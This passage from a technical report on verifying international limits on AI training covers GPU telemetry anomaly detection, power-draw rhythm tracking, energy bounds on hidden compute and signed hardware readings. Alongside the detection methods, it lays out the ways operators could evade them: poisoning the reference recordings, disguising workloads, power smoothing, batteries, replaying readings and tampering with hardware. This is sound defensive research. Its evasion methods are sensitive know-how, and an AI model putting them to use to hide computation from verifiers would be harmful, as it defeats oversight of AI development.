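Baker and colleagues describe a variant in which the verifier records the signatures by running the declared workloads on its own similar hardware. This prevents the operator from interfering with the recording, but the signatures must also hold for the operator's chips, and a hidden backdoor in the hardware could distort them. They also worry that an operator might complete the declared work in fewer chip-hours while still producing the expected readings, which would leave time for undeclared work.

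### One GPU, 23.4 hours

Kimpson found no earlier test of this method with sensors outside the chip, so he ran one and published it in November 2026. He recorded the current drawn by a single H200 for a total of 23.4 hours over several days. The model had 168 million parameters, about 1/4,000 as many as DeepSeek R1. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time.

His detector is an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees that cut up the data at random. Each tree picks one of 25 features of the current, splits the recorded windows at a random value, and repeats this until it has separated them. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few cuts. Its score is

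*s* = 2^(−*h*/*c*)

where *h* is the average number of cuts it takes to isolate the window, and *c*, about 10 here, is the number expected for data of this size. A window that takes ten cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes five scores 0.71.

Kimpson fitted the forest only to declared work. He then set the threshold at 0.629, so that 5% of the windows in separate recordings of decode and idle time from another day would exceed it.

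When training ran as a second process alongside inference, the detector flagged every window. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for each of the other four disguises, which were alternating training with inference, varying the timing of the steps, padding the work and capping the power. On a new day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. The window-level detection rates come from recordings that Kimpson used while developing the method, though he did not fit the forest to any training workloads. Only the false-alarm rates and the continuous test below use data he had held back.

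In that test, Kimpson ran the detector on a day of recordings with 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference. It caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already active when the episode began. He counted these as detections because the alarm had mostly been off between episodes in the same recordings.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The other 28 minutes were decode and produced no false alarms. That is too little time to show that the false alarm rate during decode is low, since the 95% confidence interval extends up to 6.3 an hour. The test day included no declared prefill.

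Kimpson's labelled classifier, which raised three false alarms in half an hour, also caught all 188 episodes. The declaration check was therefore not much more accurate in this experiment, and its main advantage was that it needed no examples of training.

The results partly answer Scher and Thiergart's questions. The decode signature was fairly stable. Across five runs on four days, the detector flagged only five of 850 windows, each the first window of its run. But when Kimpson built the reference from a few minutes of data on one day, the detector flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, so a verifier should record reference data on several days.

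The signature was also specific, but only by a narrow margin. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The lowest score from the hardest training run to detect was 0.658. Resampling the recordings used to set the threshold could raise the threshold to 0.641, only 0.017 below that score.

An alarm means the work was undeclared, but a high score doesn't make training more likely than any other explanation. For example, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared scientific-style computing. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

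### Loud and silent failures

The method depends entirely on the reference. Kimpson deliberately left some declared work out of it, or put training into it, and found that the check could fail in two ways. In a loud failure, the monitor keeps raising alarms on declared work, so the verifier soon notices. In a silent failure, the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work, so it looks just like a monitor that works.

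| Work used to fit the detector | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm |
| Decode | Decode | An alarm was usually on before the episode began | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Decode | Decode, idle | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms on decode or idle |

The last row could come from an honest mistake. The forest's reference data included no idle GPUs, so idle windows got very high scores. Because the threshold has to let most of the calibration windows through, it rose to 0.786, well above any score that training received with the full reference, and the detector let training through as well.

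A dishonest operator could cause the same failure by training during the recording session. Training in the recordings used to set the threshold raises it, and training in the recordings used to fit the detector makes training look normal. In Kimpson's tests, a 5 to 7% share of training was enough to hide some kinds of training completely, but not others. The inspectors therefore have to make sure that no training takes place while they record, which again requires knowing what code is running.

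A verifier can look for silent failures by running some known training and checking that the monitor raises an alarm. This would expose the faulty monitor in the last row of the table, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows, but it wouldn't expose every fault. When Kimpson added a little training to the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed all of the training that shared the GPU equally with inference. The test therefore has to use training that resembles declared work as closely as a real disguise would, so the verifier still has to imagine how an operator might cheat in order to test the monitor.

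Permitted training could cause similar trouble without cheating. If a rule allows small fine-tuning jobs, the operator will declare them and they will belong in the reference, where they may make a prohibited run look normal. The method therefore suits a complete ban on training better than a limit on the size of training runs.

### 11,000 alarms an hour

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is tolerable for one GPU, but a site with 100,000 GPUs at the same rate would have about 11,000 alarms an hour. Shavit's scheme for inspecting chips worldwide, described earlier, allowed for 232,000 inspections a year, and this one site would use them up in less than a day if each alarm led to an inspection.

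For the site to produce no more than ten false alarms a day, each GPU could raise only one every 27 years on average. If a monitor runs for *E* hours without a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/*E* per hour. To show that a detector meets this standard, the verifier would need 720,000 GPU-hours without a false alarm, such as 1,000 GPUs running for a month.

Pooling the alarms is much easier. Large training runs use many GPUs at once, so a verifier could ignore an alarm unless other GPUs in the same server raise one at the same time. Suppose the site has 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each, and false alarms occur independently and last ten seconds each. If each GPU raises *λ* false alarms an hour and each alarm lasts *d* hours, the alarms of two given GPUs overlap an average of 2*λ*²*d* times an hour, and each server has 28 pairs of GPUs.

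| GPUs in one server that must be in alarm together | False alarms at the site |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 an hour |
| 2 | 25 an hour |
| 3 | 4 a week |

Assuming the eight GPUs are independent is optimistic, because a software update or a change in customer traffic could affect all of them together. Kimpson's data come from a single GPU, so we can't use them to estimate how often that would happen. Pooling would also miss a training job small enough to fit on one GPU.

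If the rule covers only very large runs, the verifier could add up the time chips spend in alarm. The upper end of Kimpson's estimate of the false-alarm rate for idle time is about 0.1%. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would spend 216,000 chip-hours in false alarm over 90 days. The earlier example of a prohibited run, with 10^25 operations, needs 6.9 million chip-hours, about 32 times as many. A run that the monitor could detect would therefore stand out even if nobody investigated individual alarms.

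Some alarms will still need an explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking the operator for clarification, since the cause may be a crash or a restart. If the answer isn't convincing, the verifier can check the suspicious chips more often, then ask for more revealing tests or for access to the code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch the chips off during the investigation.

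Software could compare most alarms with the operator's maintenance log, but then a cheating operator would have a reason to log fake maintenance. The verifier could guard against this by also inspecting a random 1% of the alarms that the log seems to explain. An operator who relied on 300 false explanations would have a 95% chance of being inspected at least once.

### When the declared work keeps changing

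Scher and Thiergart expected that a large share of AI chips would run a fairly small number of workloads. Some companies work this way. *Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of GPUs at Meta that each run one model to analyse posts and live video. The verifier would need only a few signatures for these groups. But Meta resized them nine times, and a new copy of a model typically took more than two minutes to load. The reference would have to include loading, or every expansion could set off alarms.

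Alibaba's shared serving system would be harder to monitor. *RTP-LLM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system runs about 100 models for 6,337 business units, on both NVIDIA and AMD chips and in several number formats. New models usually go into service 14 to 28 days after release, and engineers keep updating the serving software.

A platform where customers can install their own models changes even faster. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that served 9,174 models in a year, more than half of them private. The number in use each day rose from under 100 to a peak of more than 400. The median answer also shrank from a few hundred tokens to under 100, so the balance between prefill and decode may shift even on a chip that keeps running the same model.

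Many of these models are rarely busy, so providers have good reason to put several on one GPU. In a three-week Alibaba trace cited in *C2CServe* (2026), the median active model was idle in 96% of the hours observed. In *Prism*, Yu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that the group of active models changed between 54 and 766 times an hour in four sets of serving records.

GPU sharing could be a serious problem for a declaration check. When two permitted models run together, their combined telemetry may not resemble that of either model running alone, and a hundred models make 4,950 possible pairs. Kimpson's detector correctly flagged training that shared a GPU with inference, but he didn't test whether it would also flag two permitted models sharing a GPU.

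Recording needn't take much computing. If inspectors recorded 100 models in decode and prefill, at three levels of traffic, on four different days, they would make 2,400 recordings. At about 14 minutes each, similar to most of Kimpson's, these would take roughly 570 GPU-hours. The inspectors' time is the bigger burden, because they have to witness every recording and may have to repeat some after every major update.

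They might need fewer if decode looks much the same for many models. The labelled classifiers worked on unfamiliar model families, which gives some reason to hope so. But a reference broad enough to accept every model's decode would also give someone hiding training more patterns to imitate.

Companies could make checking easier by letting inspectors record a new model version's signatures during testing, before its full release. Alibaba already tries new versions on a limited share of its traffic first, a stage that took between a day and about a week for four recent models. A rule could also require each GPU to serve only one declared model at a time, but this would be expensive for rarely used models. Yu and colleagues write that GPUs reserved for a single model are commonly in use less than 30% of the time.

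### An operator who studies the detector

Kimpson didn't test an operator who adapts to the detector. He chose his five kinds of disguise without tuning them against the detector, and they didn't include LoRA training diluted with inference, which had caused labelled classifiers the most trouble. His near-perfect detection rates therefore apply to an operator who tries to hide but doesn't know what the verifier is looking for.

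A capable operator could build a copy of the detector and practise against it, as with a labelled classifier. This would be easier here because the operator already owns the chip and runs the declared work every day. The gap between the hidden run that is hardest to detect and a plausible threshold is only 0.017, so some disguises might need only a little adjustment to evade detection.

Imitating one particular workload for weeks could still be much harder than avoiding the usual signs of training. Scher and Thiergart's case for the method depends on this, and nobody has measured it. A useful next experiment would be to give a skilled team the detector and the reference, let them adjust their training until the alarms stopped, and measure how much training they could still do.

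## What a data centre's power draw shows

The detectors described in the last two sections need a counter or a probe on every chip. A single power meter on the cable that feeds a building is easier to install and protect from tampering.

A verifier might use power readings to learn what kind of work a data centre's chips are doing, or how much. Kimpson and colleagues published a paper on each question in late 2026. In their simulations, one power meter was enough to detect most large training runs, but power readings gave only a loose bound on the amount of computation.

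### The training power cycle

GPUs in a training run draw close to their rated power while they compute, and their power can fall almost to idle while they exchange gradients. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) reports power readings from a large training job on H100s, in which most of the fluctuation repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second.

The cycle is visible in the whole building's power draw because the GPUs go through it at the same time. Suppose 10,000 GPUs each swing by 300 watts. If they swing together, the building's draw changes by 3 megawatts. If their timing is independent, most of the changes cancel out and the typical total swing is only about 30 kilowatts (300 watts × √10,000), because it grows with the square root of the number of GPUs.

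When a data centre runs inference for customers, separate copies of a model answer separate people, so their power draw shares no steady rhythm. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes repeated power fluctuations across whole facilities during training, but nothing similar during inference.

When Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 2 to 16 machines with four H100s each, the variation in total power grew in proportion to the number of machines, which is some direct evidence that power swings add up across machines. Kimpson and colleagues used a single A100, which had no gradients to exchange, and found that the training cycle changed its power draw by only about 0.4%. A building meter is therefore best suited to the large runs that the single-chip studies couldn't include.

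### Following a rhythm that drifts

Real training runs don't keep perfect time. Every step waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheated chip or congested link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. A detector that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses track of it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows the rhythm as it moves:

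1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames. Each lasts 16 seconds, and a new one starts every 8 seconds.
2. For each frame, calculate how strongly the power rises and falls at each of 23 rates between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second.
3. Divide each strength by the frame's median and take the logarithm. The result, *L*, is near zero for an ordinary rate and high for one that stands out.
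4. Pick one rate in each frame to form a path with the highest possible total of *L*, after subtracting one point for every place the path moves up or down the list of rates.
5. Divide that total by the number of frames to get a score, *V*, and flag the recording if *V* is above a threshold.

As a formula, the score is

*V* = (1/*N*) × max [ Σ *L*(*k*ⱼ, *j*) − Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ]

where *N* is the number of frames and *k*ⱼ is the position in the list of the rate chosen for frame *j*.

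If a training run's rhythm is 20 times as strong as the median, *L* is about 3. When the rhythm moves two places, following it subtracts two points but adds about three, so the best path usually follows it. Inference also has strong rates in some frames, but they tend to be far apart in consecutive frames, and the penalty for jumping between them cancels the gain. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

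There are about 10^49 possible paths, far too many to try. The Viterbi algorithm, which gives the tracker its name, goes through the frames in order and keeps only the best path ending at each rate. That takes about 19,000 comparisons.

### Results on simulated data centres

Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power traces because they had no readings from a large data centre. The training half of the simulation is based on Ko and Zhu (2025), *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, a study of grid stability. In it, GPUs compute for 55 to 80% of each training step, and power falls by about 30% while they communicate. In each simulated data centre, one main job used 90% of the AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs used the rest. The tracker had to classify the main job as training or inference.

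With the threshold set to flag 1% of the inference recordings, the tracker detected every training run whose rhythm drifted moderately and 96% of those with the most extreme drift. A standard fixed-frequency test detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

Two readings a second are enough, provided that each is an average over no more than half a second. A one-second average of a one-second cycle always includes one whole high phase and one whole low phase, so the cycle disappears. For a cycle that repeats *f* times a second and readings averaged over *τ* seconds, the share of the swing that survives is

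|sin(π*fτ*) / (π*fτ*)|

At one cycle a second, half-second averages keep 64% of the swing and one-second averages keep none. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averages.

A data centre's own equipment may not meet this requirement, in which case a verifier would have to bring a meter that takes more frequent readings. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 GPUs. The power supplies in each rack report one-second averages, and the monitoring system records them every few seconds.

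The range of rates the tracker searches may be a bigger problem than the meter. Scher and Thiergart assumed a training step of 6.2 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B, which repeats 0.16 times a second, and the tracker doesn't search below 0.3. Choukse and colleagues report that the power swings of large jobs can be tens of seconds apart. A verifier could search slower rates by using longer frames, but Kimpson and colleagues didn't test this. Large runs may also have faster power swings. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations of 5 to 30 cycles a second within the high-power phase, too fast for a meter that takes two readings a second.

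The inference half of the simulation has weaker support. Ko and Zhu didn't model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model from published descriptions of serving software. They deliberately made its power fluctuations large to avoid giving the tracker an easy test, but they haven't compared the model with measured power.

### What it costs to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues then gave the operator full knowledge of the detector and tried eight kinds of disguise, at 46 settings in all. The tracker caught at least 95% of the runs at 43 of those settings. The table also includes a second version of the most successful disguise, which they tested separately.

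| Kind of disguise | Lowest detection rate in five-minute windows | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random idle time between steps | 76% | 159% more time |
| Gradual changes in the rhythm | 97% | 356% more time at one strong setting |
| Varying the work in each step, first version | 45% | 267% more compute |
| Varying the work in each step, second version | 27% | 93% more compute |
| Five other kinds | 100% | Mostly not measured |

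Varying the work doesn't slow the chips down, but the model learns less from the same text. A step that covers more text gives a more accurate gradient, with diminishing returns. In a standard approximation, a step on an amount of text *B* makes this share of the best possible progress:

*B* / (*B* + *B*ₙ)

*B*ₙ measures how much the gradient varies between pieces of text. In this experiment it was about 14 small batches. A normal step used 8, which gives 36%, and a step with eight times as much text gives 82%. Eight times the computing therefore produces only about 2.3 times the progress.

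The 93% and 267% overheads come from training a model with 30 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so the overhead for a large model could be quite different. The range also overstates the overhead of hiding, because an operator would choose the second version, which hides more windows than the first with much less overhead. Tuning the training to suit the disguise reduced the second version's overhead to 81%.

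A 93% increase would raise the prohibited run in the earlier example from 6.9 million chip-hours to 13.3 million. The disguised run would still fit within the 17.9 million chip-hours the operator reported for answering customers over 90 days, but would leave only about a quarter of them for that work.

### Watching for a whole day

Real training runs last for days or months, so the verifier gets many chances. To combine them, Kimpson and colleagues first find *p* for each five-minute window, the share of inference windows that score at least as high. They convert it into

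*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

and multiply the values of *e* together as the day goes on. If the product passes 1,000, the test raises an alarm. A window in the top 1% multiplies the product by 5, and an ordinary one with *p* at 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71, so five top-1% windows in a row are enough.

For permitted work, *e* averages one. If the windows are independent, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 is then at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the test raised three false alarms.

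Within six hours, the test caught every run that used the first version of the disguise. Of the runs that used the second version, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. More time would catch few of the remaining 13%, because for nearly all of them the product didn't tend to grow. These runs had step rates in one part of the range, so an operator who could choose the rate might escape detection more than 13% of the time.

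### From energy to an amount of computing

To estimate the amount of work, a verifier can start from the fact that every operation uses some energy:

*E* = *rC* + *E*₀

*E* is the total energy, *r* the average energy per operation, *C* the number of operations, and *E*₀ the energy used by cooling, idle circuits and other overhead. If the verifier knew *r* and *E*₀, it could calculate *C* as (*E* − *E*₀)/*r*.

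The operator controls *r*, and a power meter doesn't reveal it. In the second paper, Kimpson and colleagues measured how much *r* varies on an A100. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Using different values changed it by a factor of 1.9, because multiplying by zero switches fewer transistors than multiplying by most other numbers.

The verifier has to accept any total that honest work could explain. An operator can therefore do the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy saved on hidden work. The bound *β* is the largest amount of hidden work that the energy reading can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format:

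*β* = the smaller of [*h*(*r*ₕᵢ − *r*ₗₒ) + Δ*P*₀/*F*] / *r*꜀ and (1 − *h*)*γ*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value on the A100 |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | Share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses | 0.42 in the worst case |
| *r*ₕᵢ | Highest energy per declared operation | 2.19 picojoules |
| *r*ₗₒ | Lowest energy per declared operation | 1.10 picojoules |
| *r*꜀ | Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
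| Δ*P*₀ | Difference between the highest and lowest overhead | 41.2 watts |
| *F* | Top speed in the declared format | 312 trillion operations a second |
| *γ* | Speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one | 2 |

A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. The first expression is a limit on energy, and the second is a limit on time, since hidden work must fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

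If the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity, it performs 131 trillion operations in one second. Honest work could use between 144 and 287 joules on that many operations, so an operator who keeps to the minimum frees 143 joules for hidden work. Keeping the overhead low frees another 41. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, these 184 joules are enough for 361 trillion hidden operations. The chip can just fit them into the remaining 58% of the second by using 8-bit numbers, which it processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers in the declared work. Dividing 361 trillion by the chip's 16-bit capacity of 312 trillion operations per second gives a *β* of 1.16. The hidden work is nearly three times the size of the declared work.

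### How far extra knowledge lowers the bound

The value of 1.16 already assumes that the verifier can confirm that the declared work ran in the declared number format. It is an upper limit, because a real schedule may not be able to reach all the extreme values at once. To find a lower limit, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same declared work in two ways on an A100. One run used numbers that take more energy to multiply, while the other used numbers that take less and added hidden work until the energy totals matched. The hidden work reached 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

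The bound falls as the verifier learns more or makes stronger assumptions. Each row keeps the conditions above it.

| Added condition | *β* |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| The verifier reruns that work on its own chips and knows the operator's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a measured language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

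The second row depends on verifiers reading the clock speed of a chip they don't trust, which they can't yet do. Without that reading, rerunning the declared work leaves *β* at about 1.

The third row matters because the hidden operations that use the least energy are useless, since they multiply zeros. In the language-model layer, which processed real text, each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much. Using that number in the worked example without the second row's condition gives a worst case of about 0.40. This may be the most realistic of the figures for a verifier today, though it is based on only two versions of a layer from one small model.

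The example site's 10,000 accelerators could perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at full speed. If the A100 figures applied there, a *β* of 0.40 would leave enough capacity for three prohibited runs of 10^25 operations. Even a *β* of 0.059 would leave enough for almost half a run in that time, so the operator could finish one in about six and a half months. Kimpson and colleagues haven't worked out the bound for many chips sharing one meter, where the operator could also choose how to divide the declared work among the chips.

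Power readings are better for identifying the kind of work than for estimating the amount, because the two depend on different features of the signal. The tracker identifies the kind of work from timing. It compares each rate with others in the same frame, so halving the energy used by every operation would leave the score unchanged. The operator can remove the rhythm only by changing how the training runs. An estimate of the amount uses the total energy, and the operator can change the energy per operation without changing the rhythm. The height of the swings also depends on the energy per operation, so it doesn't solve this problem.

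A verifier enforcing a size limit could learn from a data centre's power meter that a large synchronized job is probably running, but would need something else, such as an inspection or a record of chip-hours used, to tell whether the job exceeds the limit.

### Power smoothing installed for the grid

Operators also have a legitimate reason to remove the rhythm, because it can disturb the power grid. Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA warn that training can make a site's demand swing by tens of megawatts or more, at rates close to the natural oscillations of power lines and generators. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida caused an oscillation when its output swung by about 200 megawatts, and they expect that large training jobs could produce bigger swings. An electricity company might therefore limit fluctuations that repeat between 0.1 and 20 times a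 second, a range that includes every rate the tracker searches.

Data centres can smooth their power draw by giving GPUs pointless work whenever the GPUs' power would otherwise fall. Ardestani and colleagues wrote a program for Meta's site that does this with dummy matrix calculations and can draw up to 800 watts per GPU. It removed the training pulses from the site's power draw and slowed training by less than 3%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software for its cloud.

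This seriously challenges the claim that hiding carries a large overhead, because 3% is far less than 93%. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguise most like Meta's, raising the power between bursts of computing, never escaped the tracker. That might hold at a real site, since Meta's engineers only needed to make the swings safe for the grid, and a faint remaining rhythm can still stand out if everything else is quiet. But the small training jobs in the simulation kept their own rhythms, and the tracker may have detected those instead. Running the tracker on power readings from a smoothed site would settle this.

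Dummy work also makes it harder to estimate how much real work a data centre is doing. An operator who runs dummy work could claim that energy used for hidden training went to the dummy work instead.

Some chips can now smooth their own power draw. On NVIDIA's GB200, an operator can set a minimum power level of up to 90% of the rated maximum. In a simulation based on a real training job, Choukse and colleagues found that setting a minimum increased energy use by 10.5%. Swings of at least 20% of rated power can remain, because short peaks exceed the rated maximum. Choukse and colleagues expect the feature to last reasonably well over a GPU's normal five-year life, whereas Oracle expects it to last one to two years, depending on use.

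### Batteries

Energy storage can flatten the load without wasting energy on dummy work. Suppose a rack draws 100 kilowatts for 0.65 seconds and 70 kilowatts for the next 0.35, an average of 89.5 kilowatts. To keep the supply at that level, the storage has to deliver 10.5 kilowatts during each high phase, or about 1.9 watt-hours, which is less than a phone battery holds. The difficulty is that the storage must charge and discharge about 86,000 times a day, which supercapacitors tolerate much better than batteries, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026).

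*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a rack-level prototype that needs no changes to the training software. The parts may not cost much either. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), from the same Stanford group, describes a closely related design that handles 10 kilowatts with $3,500 of parts. At the same cost per kilowatt, the parts for a site like Meta's would cost about $53 million, or $630 per GPU.

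Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate energy storage large enough to flatten the load completely, and they accept that such storage would hide training from a meter on the building's supply. They propose putting a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, because it has to charge and discharge in time with the training. That is simple when the storage is one large unit outside the computer hall. But Choukse and colleagues concluded that the best place for storage is inside each rack, so the verifier would need a meter in every rack and would lose much of the convenience of metering the building.

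If an operator claims that a site only runs inference, a verifier could ask it to switch off the site's power smoothing, which inference needs much less than training does. Programs that smooth power draw by running dummy work are easy to stop. Energy storage might be harder to disconnect if it also provides backup power.

### Several jobs and looser timing

A building's power meter measures the combined draw of every job inside, but this doesn't necessarily hide a large run. Kimpson and colleagues built three classifiers from the same kind of power traces, and these still flagged every simulated run when unrelated work made up half the load. The tracker also detected every run when the main job's share fell to 20%, but other training and fine-tuning jobs used the freed power, so this is weak evidence that it could detect a small run among many inference jobs.

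Power readings are harder to interpret when some training is permitted. If an operator may run jobs up to a certain size, the rhythms of those jobs will appear in the readings too, and the meter can't show which job a rhythm belongs to or whether one job is over the limit.

Asynchronous training weakens the signal. If the 10,000 GPUs from the earlier example trained in 100 separate groups that didn't wait for one another, as in DiLoCo, each group's power draw would swing by 30 kilowatts. Because these swings wouldn't line up, the combined swing would typically be about 300 kilowatts, a tenth of the swing when all the GPUs train in step. Kimpson and colleagues tested only a mild version of this, a single run whose rhythm drifted and slipped. Their three classifiers caught it in 47%, 59% and 100% of recordings. They didn't test training without any synchronized steps, although Choukse and colleagues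 urge developers to explore less synchronized methods to protect the grid.

### Other loads with the same rhythm

Some permitted work draws power in a pattern that resembles training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including a scientific-style program with a regular cycle, inference requests arriving in regular waves, and a power controller switching back and forth. All three classifiers flagged each of the five as training in at least 97% of recordings.

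On an A100, the card's own power management made its power draw rise and fall 0.31 to 0.45 times a second whenever the load varied. This effect should matter less for a whole building, because the controllers on different cards aren't synchronized.

When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 64 GPUs, the total power draw varied between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. The swings were especially large during evaluation, when the model was generating test images and its weights weren't changing. A company that generates images in large batches might therefore produce similar swings without training anything, though the tracker would flag them only if they repeated steadily at a rate within its range.

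Gravitational-wave astronomers keep lists of the rhythms their own equipment produces and discard signals that match. A verifier could make a similar list for each data centre after inspecting its hardware and recording its permitted work. An operator who knew the list could try to make a training run match a listed rhythm, so the verifier would still have to investigate some matches.

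## Whether the readings can be trusted

Every detector described so far relies on true readings. If an operator hides training by replaying old readings taken while serving customers, a classifier will flag them only as often as it wrongly flags real readings of that kind. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would then detect about 3% of training, its false-alarm rate, instead of 98.9%. A more accurate classifier would flag even fewer of the replayed readings, because it would raise fewer false alarms.

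### Who can change a reading

A reading passes through several layers before it reaches the verifier, and anyone who controls one of them can change it. For example, a sensor measures the power, and the GPU's firmware (its built-in control software) stores the value. The driver on the host computer then fetches it, a monitoring program records it, and a network sends it to the verifier.

A cloud tenant usually controls none of the components that produce the telemetry, so it can't forge the readings if the provider collects them below the level of the tenant's own programs.

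Some providers rent out whole machines and let the customer install the operating system, so they may not be able to trust readings taken through it. These providers would need readings from somewhere else, such as their own power supplies or network switches.

An operator who owns the machine controls the driver, the monitoring program and the network connection. The firmware is harder to change because the manufacturer signs it. But NVIDIA doesn't publish the firmware's source code, so a verifier has to rely on the company's account of how it produces a reading.

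### What a trustworthy reading needs

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a working monitor would need in addition to a classifier:

- **A tamper-resistant reading path.** The monitoring program has to get the counter values from a source that the operator can't alter, such as a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware.
- **Signed and fresh messages.** The verifier must be able to tell that a message came from the right chip, that nobody changed it, and that it isn't an old one.
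- **Verified monitoring software.** Otherwise the operator could install a copy of the monitor that labels everything as inference.

More software needs checking if the classifier runs on the operator's machines. If the verifier runs it elsewhere, only the small program that collects the readings needs checking, but more data has to leave the building.

Signed messages use a pair of keys. The chip keeps a private key that never leaves it, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate with the matching public key. A signed reading could work like this:

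1. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. A protected part of the chip records the counters for the next 30 seconds.
3. It combines the readings with the nonce, the chip's serial number, a running message number and a hash of the monitoring software.
4. It signs the result with the private key.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the public key, then checks that the nonce, serial number, message number and software hash are the ones it expected.

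In symbols, the chip sends its message together with the signature

*σ* = Sign(*k*, *H*(*r*, *i*, *n*, *x*, *h*))

where *k* is the private key, *H* a hash function, *r* the nonce, *i* the serial number, *n* the message number, *x* the readings and *h* the software hash.

If the operator changes a power reading from 690 watts to 310 after the chip has signed it, the signature no longer matches. If the operator submits a recording from yesterday, it contains yesterday's nonce, and readings taken from a nearby idle chip contain the wrong serial number.

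The operator can still block messages, and ordinary network faults will also lose some. If 0.1% of windows go missing in the earlier example of a site with 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, the gaps total 21,600 chip-hours, far too few to hide a prohibited run that needs 6.9 million. A verifier could therefore tolerate scattered gaps if it added them up and investigated any chip that stopped reporting for long.

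A few ordinary servers could check the signatures from a site with 100,000 GPUs. If each GPU sent one message every 30 seconds, the site would produce about 3,300 signatures a second.

A signature can't show that the sensor's reading was accurate. An operator who alters a measurement before the chip signs it, or who extracts the private key, can send false readings that pass every check. The scheme therefore depends on how well the hardware resists tampering by an owner who has plenty of time.

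### Secure processors and enclosures

One approach is to build the protection into the accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues, for example, describe chips that would report their own computing and location. Another approach is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a design Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2025 that puts a separate secure processor beside the accelerator and seals both in an enclosure. Rahman and Tajdari argue that if hardware like this protected the readings, software tricks alone couldn't defeat a monitor that also used power meters and network counters.

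A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks if somebody has opened it, so it helps only if an inspector looks. If an operator had opened 1% of a site's enclosures, inspectors who examined 299 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A tamper-responsive enclosure instead erases the chip's private key when somebody opens it, after which the chip can't sign anything. This type needs fewer inspections, but a false trigger during a repair could disable an expensive accelerator.

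Rahman and Tajdari end their paper by asking whether anyone can build the hardware their classifier needs. Monfared and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that even high-end GPUs such as the H100 had no sealed log of their own use. But manufacturers already sell part of what is needed, under the name "confidential computing."

Confidential computing protects a customer's data from the company that owns the machine. It encrypts the data while the chips work on it, and lets the customer check that the hardware and firmware are genuine before sending anything. A verifier would like to use this check, called attestation, but a genuine GPU with genuine firmware can train a model as easily as it can serve one. Monfared and colleagues note that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't guarantee an account of how the GPU's resources are used.

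Its security is also weaker than a treaty would need. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected environments on Intel and AMD processors, and Monfared and colleagues cite practical, low-cost attacks on NVIDIA's. NVIDIA explicitly does not promise protection against advanced physical attacks. That is reasonable for a bank renting GPUs from a large cloud company, which has little reason to take its own chips apart. But an operator hiding a training run from a rival state has a reason to take them apart and a laboratory to do it in.

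Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer. Intel's attestation service can check evidence from NVIDIA GPUs locally, but it still relies on NVIDIA for the reference values and certificate status. A US regulator might accept this, but China might not accept an American company's word about American data centres, and the US government would probably have the same doubts about chips from Huawei.

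### What NVIDIA's monitoring service does

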